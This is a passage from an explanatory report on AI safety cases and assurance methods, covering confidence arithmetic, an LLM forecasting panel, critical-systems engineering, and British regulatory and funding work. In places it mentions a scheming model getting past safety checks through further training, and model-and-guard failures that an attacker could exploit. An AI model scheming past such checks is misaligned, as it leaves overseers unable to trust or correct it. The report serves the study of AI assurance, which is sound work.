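Barrett and colleagues did this calculation for the part of their argument about the seven-day limit. That part has seven elements: three pieces of evidence, an assumption attached to each, and the assumption that there is no delay between steps. For illustration, they gave these elements confidences of between 60% and 90%. Multiplying the confidences gives 17%. The corresponding doubts add up to 150%, so the guaranteed minimum confidence is zero. To reach 95% overall by either method, each element would need about 99.3%. It is hard to see how anyone could be that confident that executives would withdraw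 a profitable product within a day. The seven-day argument is also only a small part of the full safety case.

(The paper says that adding up doubts also assumes independence. This is a slip. The minimum holds however the claims are related, as Bloomfield and Rushby's summary of the formulas confirms.)

The arithmetic has the side effect of penalising thoroughness, because each assumption an author makes explicit adds another number below 100%. A developer who left C2.2 unchanged from the template and declared 90% confidence in it would appear to have a better safety case than one who did the same work as Barrett and colleagues. Assurance 2.0 allows assessors to raise a figure by hand to reward careful reasoning, but Barrett and colleagues found such adjustments subjective and hard for others to reproduce.

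### A panel of language models

The argument starts from confidence figures that someone has to supply. Barrett and colleagues lacked the time and access to recruit human experts, so they tried language models. They adapted the Delphi method, in which experts estimate a probability separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and then estimate again.

The panel consisted of 50 copies of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, with 40 professional roles, such as macroeconomist or technology futurist, divided among them. It went through up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of the estimates fell below ten percentage points. The final average gave more weight to copies whose answers had changed little between rounds.

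They first tried the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, about events after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters: its stated probabilities more closely matched how often things happened, even though the humans had more recent news, sometimes by more than six months. But calibration is a limited test, because a forecaster who gave every question the same average probability could be well calibrated without being able to tell likely events from unlikely ones, and the panel did tend to avoid extreme answers. The questions were also about general events, not a safety case.

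Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel how likely each of the template's eight defeaters was to hold. The panel put seven of them between 62% and 73%. It put the eighth, that a scheming model could get past the check by further training, at 19%. Taken literally, these figures imply at least a 73% chance that one or more defeaters hold, however the eight are related. Barrett and colleagues expected further work on the safety case to deal with most of them.

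When the authors repeated the exercise ten times, the estimates varied by only four to seven points. They count this as an advantage because an outsider could reproduce the figures. Reproducibility is useful for an audit, but it is little evidence of accuracy, because fifty copies of one model have the same training and are likely to make the same mistakes, whatever job titles they are given. The authors also didn't use the panel's estimates to calculate the 17% figure, and made up the inputs instead. They concluded that, for now, developers should use human experts, perhaps with help from language models.

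### Whether to use numbers at all

Assurance researchers were arguing about numerical confidence well before frontier AI developers took up safety cases. In 2017 Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA published a review of twelve methods for calculating confidence and found that all of them could produce implausible results. In one of several examples that Bloomfield and Rushby discuss from the review, a system counts as safe because its makers have eliminated every hazard on a list. When Graydon and Holloway cut the confidence that the list was complete from 85% to 0.01%, the calculated confidence in safety fell only from 89.5% to 86.4%.

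Barrett and colleagues cite an interview study of how 19 practitioners gain confidence in safety cases. Thirteen viewed numerical methods negatively and only one viewed them positively. Some doubted that anyone could reduce a nuanced judgement about evidence to a single number.

The argument for numbers is that words can mislead as well. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the Bay of Pigs invasion, where officials had different ideas of what a "fair chance" of success meant. As a counterexample, they cite the Challenger disaster, before which engineers worried about how the space shuttle's seals would behave in the cold, while managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the danger.

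In their own view, assessors should calculate confidence only after they have checked that the argument is logically sound and dealt with the objections to it. An argument with a hopeless list of hazards would fail before the calculation. This answers the NASA example well but helps less with C2.2, where the difficulty is deciding whether the evidence is good enough.

In December 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending that assessors multiply confidences or add doubts as a general method, because the resulting confidence at the top of a large argument is always very low and hardly depends on the argument's content. They now advise choosing a formula based on how the claims are related. If two claims are independent reasons to believe the same thing, the assessor multiplies the doubts, so doubts of 5% and 10% give a combined doubt of 0.5%, or 99.5% confidence. If each claim depends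 on the one before, the assessor still multiplies the confidences.

For three claims held at 90%, 85% and 80%, Bloomfield and Rushby's summary gives results ranging from 55% to 99.7%, depending on the formula. A regulator who received only the final percentage would learn very little.

Where claims cover separate hazards, one of their formulas takes a weighted average of the confidence in each claim. In their example, confidences of 90%, 95% and 80% combine to give 90.5%. This is a sensible estimate of the chance that the system will cope with whichever hazard arises, but the chance that all three claims are true can't be higher than 80%. The cyber template's claim about conventional attacks requires every risk model to be harmless, so an average would overstate confidence in it.

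Bloomfield and Rushby also reworked the example from Barrett and colleagues. Detection, revision and withdrawal form a chain in which each step depends on the last, so multiplication is correct here. It gives 22%, or 17% once the assumption about delays is included, so confidence in the argument remains low even with the better method. An example that began with AISI's template now appears in the assurance researchers' account of their method, which is unusual because the AI safety institutes have done most of the borrowing. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute their change of advice to the kind of weakness the NASA review had found, not to the AI work.

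Barrett and colleagues agreed with Bloomfield and Rushby's view at the time that the absolute figures deserve little trust but can help in comparing one version of an argument with another. For example, refuting the objection about slow detection would raise confidence in the seven-day limit from 17% to 25%, while refuting the one about ignored shutdown procedures would raise it only to 20%. Barrett and colleagues also judged the detection problem easier to investigate and more likely to be real, so they would tackle it first.

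They still recommended methods like Assurance 2.0 for more capable systems, because looking for doubts improves a safety case whatever confidence figure results. They wanted common guidelines for assessing confidence, and they wanted people from outside the company to act as challengers. As a realistic goal, they proposed that developers and regulators reach a detailed shared understanding of the risks and of how rigorously the developer has tried to reduce them.

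Their other suggestion was to put the number inside the claim. A developer would say that the probability of cyber harm above a stated sum is no more than a stated percentage, instead of saying that the risk is acceptable. Engineers could then change the system or the argument until they met the target. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer this approach where it is possible. But it requires connecting test results to such a figure, a step the template deliberately leaves out on the grounds that nobody could yet do it reliably.

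### Whether anyone used the template

The AI Security Institute announced the template on 14 November 2024, invited developers to apply it to real systems, and offered to work with those that did. A short search found no published safety case for a real model that follows the template, and no sign that AISI revised C2.2 after either paper. The public record lists only the 12 November 2024 version of Goemans and colleagues' paper. The search was too limited to rule out later use, and a developer could have used the template internally without saying so.

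AISI's later sketch on misuse safeguards, by Clymer and colleagues (May 2025), puts its numerical estimate of risk inside the argument, much as Barrett and colleagues had suggested. It does not revise the template, because it is not an inability argument.

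## The November 2024 conference and the critical-systems paper written for it

A week after announcing the cyber template, AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI held an invitation-only conference on safety frameworks in the San Francisco Bay Area. AISI had asked its guests what AI companies could learn from other industries. In response, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby wrote a paper on how engineers assure aircraft and reactors, and how assuring AI might go wrong.

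### Who was invited

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. They also agreed to stop developing or deploying any model whose risks they could not sufficiently address, according to a UK government press release of 19 September 2024, *UK to bring global AI developers together ahead of AI Action Summit*. At the conference, on 21 and 22 November, the companies could compare drafts and hear from researchers before the deadline.

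The AI Security Institute's *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks* reproduces the call for submissions that AISI sent to invitees, about 100 of whom were expected to attend. The call lists twelve topics, including model testing, thresholds for intolerable risk and cybersecurity. Two of them mention other industries. On improving safety frameworks, AISI asked, "How can we adapt best practices from other industries?" It asked a similar question about companies' internal governance.

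Two replies to freedom-of-information requests show whom the organisers had in mind. In the first, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* (2024) of 27 September, officials said the main audience was staff at the sixteen companies who were working on the commitments. Researchers in related areas, such as risk modelling, came second. Officials refused to name individuals, so the requester asked for organisations instead, and the department's second *Response* (2024), of 7 October, named 44. (It calls them "signatories to the commitments", which must be a slip, since the list consists largely of universities, charities and government bodies.)

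Most of the 44 invited organisations are known for work on AI or technology policy. The exceptions include the University of York and City University of London, which have two of Britain's main assurance groups, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors. AISI therefore invited the assurance community, but as a small minority at an event with room for 90 people by the department's count. The list doesn't show who accepted, or which department at York or City received the invitation. Bloomfield works at City, but Rushby's employer, SRI International, is not on the list.

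Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, thanks the conference's participants and organisers for feedback on earlier versions. Bloomfield and Rushby also had time to revise, since they dated their paper 16 December, more than three weeks after the event, but their acknowledgements mention only the two institutions that funded them. The firm evidence of collaboration is therefore limited to an invitation and the paper written in response.

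### Eight steps, from autopilots to language models

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, call themselves outsiders to AI, though each had written about assuring AI software as early as 1988. They divide the engineering of a critical system into eight steps, simplified here and illustrated with an aircraft's autopilot. The right-hand column gives the difficulty each step presents for a general-purpose model.

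| Step | What engineers do for an autopilot | Difficulty for a general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Environment | Describe the aircraft, the weather, the sensors and the crew | The developer doesn't know where people will use the model |
| 2. System requirements | State what the autopilot must achieve, such as holding an altitude within a set range | Each application needs something different |
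| 3. Hazard analysis | Look for circumstances that could lead to harm, such as an uncommanded dive | The hazards depend on the application |
| 4. Safety requirements | Limit how often failures may happen, and forbid any single fault from causing a catastrophe | The right limit depends on the application |
| 5. Requirements validation | Check that the safety requirements deal with every hazard, including new ones that the precautions create | There is no settled list of hazards to check against |
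| 6. System specification | Describe how the autopilot will work | The behaviour comes from training, and nobody writes it down in advance |
| 7. Verification | Show that the specification and the finished product meet the safety requirements | Nobody understands the model's workings well enough |
| 8. Safety case | Argue that the other steps, taken together, justify the claim that the system is safe | The argument inherits every gap above |

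Bloomfield and Rushby say steps 1 to 5 are hard because a general-purpose model is a component used in many different products. They say steps 6 and 7 are hard for any system that depends on machine learning, even one with a single fixed use, because its makers don't know in detail how it works. They don't call any step impossible. They think the companies that build applications will have to do the first five, and they ask which general claims about a model would help those companies most.

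Aviation's record suggests that requirements validation and the steps before it matter most. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident to a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification, even though the industry relies mainly on code reviews, analysis and testing, and seldom on mathematical proof. They attribute all modern failures to inadequate requirements validation, often stemming from mistakes in earlier steps. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose software could push the nose down because of a fault in one sensor, a hazard the designers had not dealt with properly. Their claim is very broad, and presumably covers only accidents in which an aircraft's systems were at fault, since crews and weather also cause crashes.

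On this account, AI developers are worse off than aircraft makers in two ways. They can't yet do the verification that aviation does reliably, and unless they know the application, they can't finish the analysis that aviation sometimes gets wrong.

### Where the system ends

Bloomfield and Rushby mainly object that people discussing frontier AI draw the boundary of the system too narrowly. Safety is a property of a whole system in its surroundings, because that is where harm happens. The US aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and it assesses software only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft. Engineers still expect the software to be well made, just as they expect good metal in a wing, but good metal doesn't show that the wing is safe. Bloomfield and Rushby see much of what is called AI assurance as general quality control of this kind.

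A wider boundary would include the people who use a model and the infrastructure that delivers it. Aircraft designers can assume trained pilots, but a chatbot's users are members of the public, who will find uses for it that nobody planned. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world, and a company that serves one AI model to millions of people could spread a mistake just as widely.

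Bloomfield and Rushby also want a longer list of hazards. They say the Seoul commitments focus narrowly on existential risks that malicious users might cause with hypothetical future systems. They are at least as worried about what they call "Artificial Fairly General (or Fairly Good) Intelligence", meaning systems good enough to replace workers but not good enough to do the work well. These systems could cause unemployment, worse services and distrust of institutions even without malicious users.

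Their description of the commitments is too harsh. The government's press release gives misuse as one example of a severe risk, and AISI's safety case programme was about loss of control, which can happen without a malicious user. But they are right about ordinary failures, because a conference on "intolerable" risks was unlikely to spend much time on a model that gives slightly wrong advice to a great many people.

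### Who decides what is tolerable

Bloomfield and Rushby next object that nobody has said how much risk from AI is tolerable, or to whom. Britain debated this question about nuclear safety in a public inquiry, and the Health and Safety Executive later published an account of how it makes such decisions. Bloomfield and Rushby regard tolerability as a social and political question about who bears the risk and who benefits. The answers vary between technologies. People accept more risk from cars than from trains or aircraft, and according to the paper they have been 100 times less willing to accept deaths caused by self-driving cars than by human drivers.

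AI adds a problem of scale. Suppose one chatbot conversation in a million leads to serious harm. A service that handles a billion conversations a day would cause 1,000 such harms daily, but a tester who sampled 10,000 would probably see none. Somebody has to decide how to weigh many individual harms against one accident at a chemical plant under AI control. Engineers can estimate both but have no special authority to decide which is worse.

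In its call for submissions, AISI asked who should set thresholds for intolerable risk, and why. In the cyber template, "unacceptable" had deliberately been left without a number. Bloomfield and Rushby don't supply one either. They want an open and systematic assessment of hazards across many applications, so that the risks companies address match the ones society cares about. They accept that planning for the worst case is a plausible way to handle a model whose uses are unknown, but they object that the commitments include no explanation of how those particular worst cases were chosen.

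### How much a clean test record proves

The frameworks Bloomfield and Rushby examined relied on red-teaming and similar tests, which they think give very low confidence. When the tests found a problem, the usual remedy was to train the model further. They compare this to "the fox guarding the henhouse", because it relies on a component that nobody fully understands to keep itself safe.

Arithmetic supports their view of testing. If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below *p*, a tester needs a run so long that a system with failure rate *p* would get through it at most 5% of the time:

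(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. The tester therefore needs about 3/*p* trials without a failure.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed | Time on one machine, at an hour per trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 12 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4 months |
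| 1 in 1 million | about 3 million | 340 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | about 3 billion | 340,000 years |

By the same formula, even if all 50 kettles pass the test, the result shows only that fewer than about 6% of such kettles would fail it.

The last row is the aviation standard. Bloomfield and Rushby give one failure in a billion hours as the kind of rate that extreme risks demand. The qualitative version of the rule is that the failure should not happen in the lifetime of all aircraft of one type. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, would fly 90 million hours. At one failure per billion hours, the chance of at least one failure would be about 9%. But proving that rate by testing alone would take more than 30 times the fleet's lifetime hours.

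A company can test software faster than aircraft because it can run many copies at once. A million copies of a model could complete three billion hours of trials in about four months. However, a person or an automated grader would have to recognise every failure. People couldn't read that much output, and a grader that missed one failure in 100 could miss the decisive one. The trials would also have to resemble real use, including use by attackers who keep trying until something works. One observed failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours, and a retrained model would have to start again unless its developer could argue that the old results still applied.

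Red-teaming avoids some of this by looking for failures instead of waiting for them. In an afternoon, a red team can find a dangerous weakness that random testing would miss for years. If it finds nothing, though, no formula converts its effort into a failure rate, because its attempts are not a random sample.

Aircraft makers reach such low rates by combining tests with knowledge of how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with the fear that a civil nuclear reactor might explode like a bomb. Showing that the core never contains enough fissile material for such an explosion is much more convincing than estimating how unlikely a meltdown is to bring the fuel together in a dangerous arrangement. An inability argument for an AI model has the same form but weaker support, because the AI developer infers what the model can't do from the tests it failed, whereas the nuclear engineer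 knows what is in the core.

### Guards and the worst credible event

If nobody can show that a component is safe enough, engineers can add others to compensate. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to add a guard, a separate and much simpler device that checks what the main system does and intervenes when it leaves a safe range. For example, a reactor's protection system monitors a few measurements, such as pressure, temperature and flow, and acts if one goes out of bounds. It doesn't need a detailed picture of the core. Engineers then have to assure the simple guard to a high standard, but can tolerate less certainty about the complicated main system.

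Bloomfield and Rushby warn against assuming that a model and its guard fail independently. Suppose a model produces a dangerous output once in 1,000 attempts, and a guard misses one dangerous output in 1,000. If the failures are independent, a dangerous output gets through once in a million attempts. Testers could support each figure with about 3,000 trials, whereas testing the combination directly would take three million. But if the guard misses exactly the dangerous outputs the model produces, the rate stays at one in 1,000. Two AI models trained on similar data might well share blind spots, and an attacker will look for an input that defeats both. Bloomfield and Rushby think that running a second, independently developed system alongside the first probably makes the whole a good deal safer, but that it is hard to show by how much.

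Guards work best where checking an answer is easier than producing it. A guard on a chemical plant could cut the heat above a fixed temperature, regardless of the AI controller's commands. A safe range is much harder to define for a chatbot. The same paragraph of chemistry may help one reader with homework and give another the missing step in making a weapon, so the guard would need some of the understanding that makes the model hard to assure. Guards are therefore also subject to the boundary problem, because engineers can specify a good guard only once they know what the system is for.

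Defence in depth combines several such layers so that one failure is not enough to cause a disaster. Bloomfield and Rushby say that none of the company or national frameworks they examined mentioned defence in depth, although they exempt Britain's Safeguarded AI programme from the worst of their criticism. AISI's work with Redwood Research on AI control already had a similar aim.

Designers also need to know how much the defences must withstand. Nuclear engineers define design basis events, the worst credible challenges of each kind, such as the largest tsunami or the heaviest object that might hit the reactor building. A plant that survives those should survive anything milder. The security equivalent is a design basis threat, which describes an attacker. The cyber template's risk models resemble design basis threats, but the template starts with the easiest attacks, whereas reactor designers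 start with the hardest challenge they consider credible. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that AI could cause harm in so many ways that it may be difficult to list every worst case.

Some events will exceed the design basis whatever the engineers do, so the paper also calls for recovery plans. It describes a system as being in one of four states: working normally, in error, safely stopped, or causing loss. Frontier AI developers concentrate on keeping a model working normally, while critical-systems engineers also design ways to recover from the other three states. The paper applies the same reasoning to the release of a model and considers how much harm a bad decision would do before anyone noticed, and whether anyone could reverse it. For example, a company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but it can't recall one that the public has downloaded.

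### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby want all this reasoning set out in safety cases, but they find that AI researchers use the method with too little scepticism. Assurance 2.0 is their attempt to build scepticism into the method. It keeps the claims, arguments and evidence of CAE but allows only five kinds of argument step. The kettle from the beginning of the report can illustrate each kind.

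| Step | What it does | In the kettle's safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Makes a vague claim precise | "Acceptably safe" becomes a stated maximum number of fires per million kettles a year |
| Decomposition | Splits a claim into parts | Safety from every hazard becomes safety from shock, scalding and fire |
| Substitution | Replaces a claim with one about something else that supports it | A claim about kettles in people's homes becomes a claim about the kettles in the test |
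| Calculation | Works out one value from others | The chance that both cut-outs fail follows from the chance that each does |
| Evidence incorporation | Connects a piece of evidence to a claim that only reports it | The test report supports the claim that all 50 kettles switched themselves off |

Most steps also have a side-claim, a condition that must hold for the step to work. The decomposition needs the side-claim that shock, scalding and fire are the only hazards. The substitution needs the side-claim that kettles in use behave like new ones, which limescale could make false. If the lower claims and the side-claim are all true, the claim above them must be true. An author who can't meet that standard has to mark the step as weaker and justify it with special care.

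The finished argument must also be "indefeasible", meaning that no credible new information would change the conclusion. This is stricter than requiring good evidence today. The kettle makers may have no reports of limescale disabling a cut-out, but they can easily imagine such a report, and it would overturn their conclusion, so they have to investigate before they can claim the argument is finished.

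Reviewers look for such weaknesses by writing defeaters against any part of the case. A defeater may remain unrefuted only if the remaining risk is negligible. Refuted defeaters stay in the record so that a later reviewer with the same doubt can see the answer. Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend counter-cases, which are complete arguments for the opposite conclusion, to guard against confirmation bias. The Centre for the Governance of AI had suggested nearly the same idea, which it called a "risk case", a month before the conference.

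Assurance 2.0 applies the same suspicion to evidence. Reviewers ask how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a model fails a set of hacking exercises, and the developer claims that it can't hack. An incapable model would fail 99% of the time. If the testers made little effort, a capable model might also fail half the time, because nobody had drawn out its abilities. The result is then only about twice as likely under the claim as under its opposite, and a reviewer who began at 50% confidence should rise to 66%. If thorough testers had cut the capable model's chance of failing to 1%, the same test result would be 99 times as likely under the claim, and the reviewer should rise to 99%. The test score is identical in both cases. (The appendix to Bloomfield and Rushby's paper gives this measure as a logarithm, log P(E | C) / P(E | ¬C), where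 C is the claim and E the evidence.)

Assurance 2.0 would expose a safety case for frontier AI that relied on a poorly run test. But indefeasibility is hard to achieve when somebody may discover next month how to get much more out of an existing model. A developer could narrow the claim, for instance to a fixed period and a stated amount of further improvement, as the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed, but would still need to know how far improvement could go. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that the theories needed to predict a model's behaviour in use from test results don't yet exist. An outside team nevertheless used Assurance 2.0 in 2026 to review a real safety case from Google DeepMind.

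### What AISI's next paper kept

On 5 February 2025, eleven weeks after the conference, AISI staff and a co-author completed *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, 2025), a guide for companies writing safety frameworks. It summarises what companies, governments and researchers thought a good framework should contain in three areas: identifying and assessing risks, reducing them, and governance.

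The first two areas cover some of the same ground as hazard analysis and safety requirements. This overlap is little evidence of influence, because almost any account of risk management would include them, and AISI's call for submissions had listed threat modelling and risk assessment before Bloomfield and Rushby wrote anything for the conference. The scope did not move in the direction they wanted. The abstract of *Emerging Practices* defines a framework as a plan for "potential severe risks", which leaves out most of the everyday harms that worried them. It doesn't mention independent guards, Assurance 2.0 or the applications that companies build on a model. An abstract is too short to show whether the 38-page paper recommends any of these, but the framework it describes is still a company's policy for the worst risks from its own models.

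Other AISI work came closer to the assurance researchers' advice. Its February paper on safety cases listed measuring confidence and carrying test results over to new situations as open problems, both of which concerned Bloomfield and Rushby. The debate sketch of May 2025 recorded defeaters and required a setting that could tolerate the system's remaining mistakes. None of this shows that the conference paper changed AISI's approach. The cyber template, which acknowledges Bloomfield's input, had used defeaters before the conference began.

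AISI had asked what would challenge companies that had yet to write a framework. Bloomfield and Rushby answered that these companies would feel pressure to copy existing frameworks instead of thinking the issues through for themselves. By February 2025, companies had released more than eleven frameworks, as Buhl and colleagues noted in AISI's blog post. AISI's summary of emerging practice, offered as a starting point for discussion, is useful to newcomers but also makes copying easier. If all the early frameworks left out hazard analysis for real applications, a survey of them would probably leave it out too.

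AISI's main reason for its narrower focus was the severity of the risks, according to documents it and its partners wrote for other purposes. The Seoul commitments concerned risks that companies should not impose on society at all, and the conference was held to put those commitments into practice. Bloomfield and Rushby's emphasis on recovery gives this priority some support, since a society can correct a badly designed customer-service chatbot but might not recover from an engineered pandemic.

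The other reason was the lack of a fixed context of use. In October 2024 Buhl and colleagues, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, said that frontier AI's open-ended applications and opaque workings made it particularly difficult to predict whether and how it would cause harm. A developer that waited for a complete list of applications would never finish its safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby accept the difficulty, but they would choose a few representative applications, take each through all eight steps, and learn which kinds of assurance work.

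The better approach depends on the hazard. A company that builds a medical assistant on top of a general-purpose model knows who its patients and doctors are, and it can analyse what happens if the assistant recommends the wrong dose. The model's developer can't do that analysis for every customer. But the medical company has no control over a criminal who uses the same model elsewhere to plan an attack. The developer has to deal with that danger without knowing who the criminal is or what the target will be. AISI concentrated on this second kind of hazard, where the developer's responsibility is clearest. For the medical assistant, somebody still has to decide what the developer should promise the companies that build on its model. Bloomfield and Rushby raised this question in their paper but left it open.

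## Public grants and contracts to assurance researchers

Less than four months after Bloomfield and Rushby finished their paper, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the British government set up to back risky research, gave the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy £460,000 to study frontier AI in one application, self-driving cars. This is close to what Bloomfield and Rushby had recommended, but the university's announcement of 8 April 2025, *Safe autonomous driving moves a step closer thanks to new ARIA funding* (2025), doesn't mention their paper, and nothing else links the two.

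### Frontier AI at the wheel

The project's name, SAFER-ADS, stands for "Towards Safety Assurance of Frontier AI for Automated Driving Systems". Simon Burton leads the six-person team, which also includes Radu Calinescu, Kester Clegg, Jie Zou, Ioannis Stefanakos and Sepeedeh Shahbeigi.

Automated cars already use machine learning for narrow jobs, such as deciding whether an object in a camera image is a cyclist. Engineers can score such a component against labelled pictures. Scoring is much harder if a frontier model interprets a whole junction and decides when to pull out, because there may be several acceptable answers, and a bad one may become apparent only a few seconds later. The team wants to know how safety assurance changes as the AI's job grows from the first kind to the second.

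Its method is to simulate real road situations while writing a safety case for the driving system, in a form compatible with existing automotive standards and regulation. All the driving is simulated, so the safety case will need an argument that simulated roads are enough like real ones. In Assurance 2.0 this would be a substitution step, the same kind that limescale put in doubt in the kettle's safety case. The announcement describes plans and reports no results.

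The money came from ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, and SAFER-ADS accounts for less than 1 per cent of that budget. The programme's director, David Dalrymple, wants to show that developers can give AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. The approach has three components: a world model, which describes the system's surroundings mathematically; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable outcomes; and a verifier, which checks that the AI's behaviour meets the specification within the world model. For a car, the result might be a proof that the chance of passing within a metre of a pedestrian is below a stated figure, provided the world model is right.

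Bloomfield and Rushby found that this approach covered only three of their eight steps: the environment, the safety requirements and verification. It left out hazard analysis, requirements validation and the safety case, which they consider the most important and failure-prone steps. They acknowledged that the missing steps might be implicit, but wanted them made explicit.

The University of York cites a March 2018 accident in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a woman pushing her bicycle across a road away from any crossing. US investigators found that the system's designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing in such places. A verifier using a world model with the same omission could have proved the car safe.

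SAFER-ADS fills part of the gap because it includes a safety case and the standards it must fit require a hazard analysis. It also has a fixed application, and those steps are very hard without one. York had already won money from the same programme for Calinescu's ULTIMATE project, which models two kinds of uncertainty. Engineers know the odds for the first kind, such as a sensor that fails once in 10,000 readings, but only the possible outcomes for the second, such as another driver who may brake or swerve.

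### The nuclear regulator's contract

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses Britain's civil nuclear sites, began paying for advice on AI before AISI existed. Adelard started a review for it in 2020, co-written by Robin Bloomfield. ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021) contains the results, including a plan for how the regulator should prepare. In a 2024 paper on its approach to AI, ONR said the study had judged its methods fundamentally sound but suggested enhancements. ONR also said it had since made improvements based on the recommendations and commissioned a second phase. This is clearer evidence of influence than anything from the San Francisco conference.

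The second phase produced two Adelard reports, both dated 4 March 2026, which ONR published that April under the reference ONR-RRR-133. The reports don't give a price, but nuclear operators may well have paid it, since ONR's *Our research* says the regulator charges most research costs back to the companies it regulates. According to ONR, the industry forum CINIF had already provided additional funds for Adelard to write parts of a mock safety case in a 2023 trial.

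The main report, Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), is about "AI-modulated systems", Adelard's term for whole arrangements of people, organisations and equipment in which an AI component influences what happens. Adelard avoided the more common "AI-enabled" because it implies that the AI is an improvement before anyone has shown that it is.

Adelard gives the example of a language model that summarises plant data for operators. The AI-modulated system would include the operators who read the summaries, the sensors and databases that supply the data, and any software that checks the output. It would also include the company that trained the model, the training data, the cloud service that runs the model, and the people who decide whether to accept it. Bloomfield and Rushby had asked for a wider system boundary, and Adelard lists what engineers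 should include in it.

### What Adelard could not find a way to assure

Engineers normally assure software by showing that it meets its specification. Adelard points out that if somebody could write down the right output for every input, they could probably build the system without AI. In practice, the training data serves as the specification, and it may not match what the designers wanted.

Trained models are also harder to repair than conventional software, in which an engineer can usually find the faulty lines, correct them and retest the parts they affect. Developers correct a model by changing its data or training, which can alter its behaviour on every input, including those it used to handle well. Even changing the order of the training data can produce a significantly different model. Adelard therefore expects almost any update to require complete retesting.

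These problems weaken both halves of the argument that British nuclear operators make for computer-based safety systems. The first half, "production excellence", shows that the makers followed good practice at every stage. For AI, nobody has settled what good practice is, and following it might not prevent errors. The second half is a set of independent checks on the finished product, but with a trained model the checkers can do little except feed it inputs and look at the outputs. Testers of ordinary software concentrate on boundary values, such as the temperature at which an alarm should sound, because they know how the program behaves between them, whereas an AI model can fail in the middle of a range where every nearby test succeeded.

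Adelard doubts that human supervision is enough to guard against AI errors. Language models' errors read well, which makes them hard for a supervisor to notice. An operator could also mistake an unusual but correct action for a fault and interrupt it. Adelard advises operators not to rely on the confidence figures that some models output with their answers, because it found little evidence that these figures match the chance of being right. It also warns that organisations may use the supervisor as a "liability sink", someone to blame for mistakes that nobody could have caught.

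Adelard concludes that no AI component can currently be shown to be as reliable as conventional software, and that for all but the simplest applications the obstacles are "effectively insurmountable" with today's technology. AI could still be justified at a nuclear site because ALARP applies to the total risk, and a robot that sometimes makes mistakes might lower the total if it keeps workers out of a radioactive building. The operator would have to show that the rest of the system can tolerate the robot's mistakes, or detect them and recover.

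The second report, Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), grades uses of AI by how much a failure would affect the plant's safety functions and how easily anyone would notice it.

| | No effect on safety functions | Minor effect | Significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures easy to detect | Low | Low | Medium |
| Failures hard to detect | Low | Medium | High |

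A plausible but wrong summary belongs in the bottom row. The table leaves out how often failures happen because Adelard thinks this may be too hard to estimate for AI. That is a large omission in a grading of risk, but a regulator can still use the table to decide which applications to consider first.

Adelard recommends starting with uses that barely affect safety, such as predicting when a part will need maintenance, then moving to systems whose behaviour conventional guards can keep within limits. Safety-critical uses would come only much later. The plan has three overlapping phases, and Adelard puts the industry early in the first. It doesn't expect operators to be able to justify using "generalised AI tools" until the third, which it places three to ten years away.

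### How much of this concerned frontier AI

Adelard's study covered image recognition, robots and expert systems as well as language models, but its findings still apply to language models. Stroud, who summarised the study on 6 May 2026 for Working Group 10.4 of the International Federation for Information Processing, said that most of its observations were not specific to the nuclear industry. Anyone who puts AI into a safety-critical system will have to deal with them. Stroud works at Adelard, so this is the firm's own view of its work, but the problems with specifications and testing clearly aren't limited to nuclear systems.

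Adelard made little use of AISI's research. The main report's bibliography has 38 entries, and the only one Adelard attributes to the institute is the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of general-purpose AI by about 100 experts. The bibliography includes none of AISI's papers on safety cases, although Bloomfield had given feedback on one.

The two programmes could have helped each other. Adelard wants researchers to draw up assurance principles for nuclear AI, turn them into claims, and check whether AI vendors' evidence supports those claims. This is a practical version of the question Bloomfield and Rushby left open, about what a model's developer should promise the companies that build on it. AISI tests the vendors' models and knows a good deal about how strong such evidence is.

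ONR also drew on expertise from York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy for a seven-month "sandbox", in which regulators and companies worked out together how to assure new technology. ONR (2026) published the findings in May 2026, and its *Regulatory sandboxing* thanks the Centre, among others, for practical examples and expertise. The government's Regulatory Innovation Office funded the project, which dealt with computer vision and data classification, not frontier AI.

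### Grants from AISI itself

AISI also offered funding through its Systemic AI Safety Grants, which it announced at the Seoul summit in May 2024 and opened to applications that October. The scheme seemed well suited to assurance researchers because it covered the infrastructure and services that use AI as well as the models. The reading list in AISI's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* included papers on system safety and the assurance of AI-based systems.

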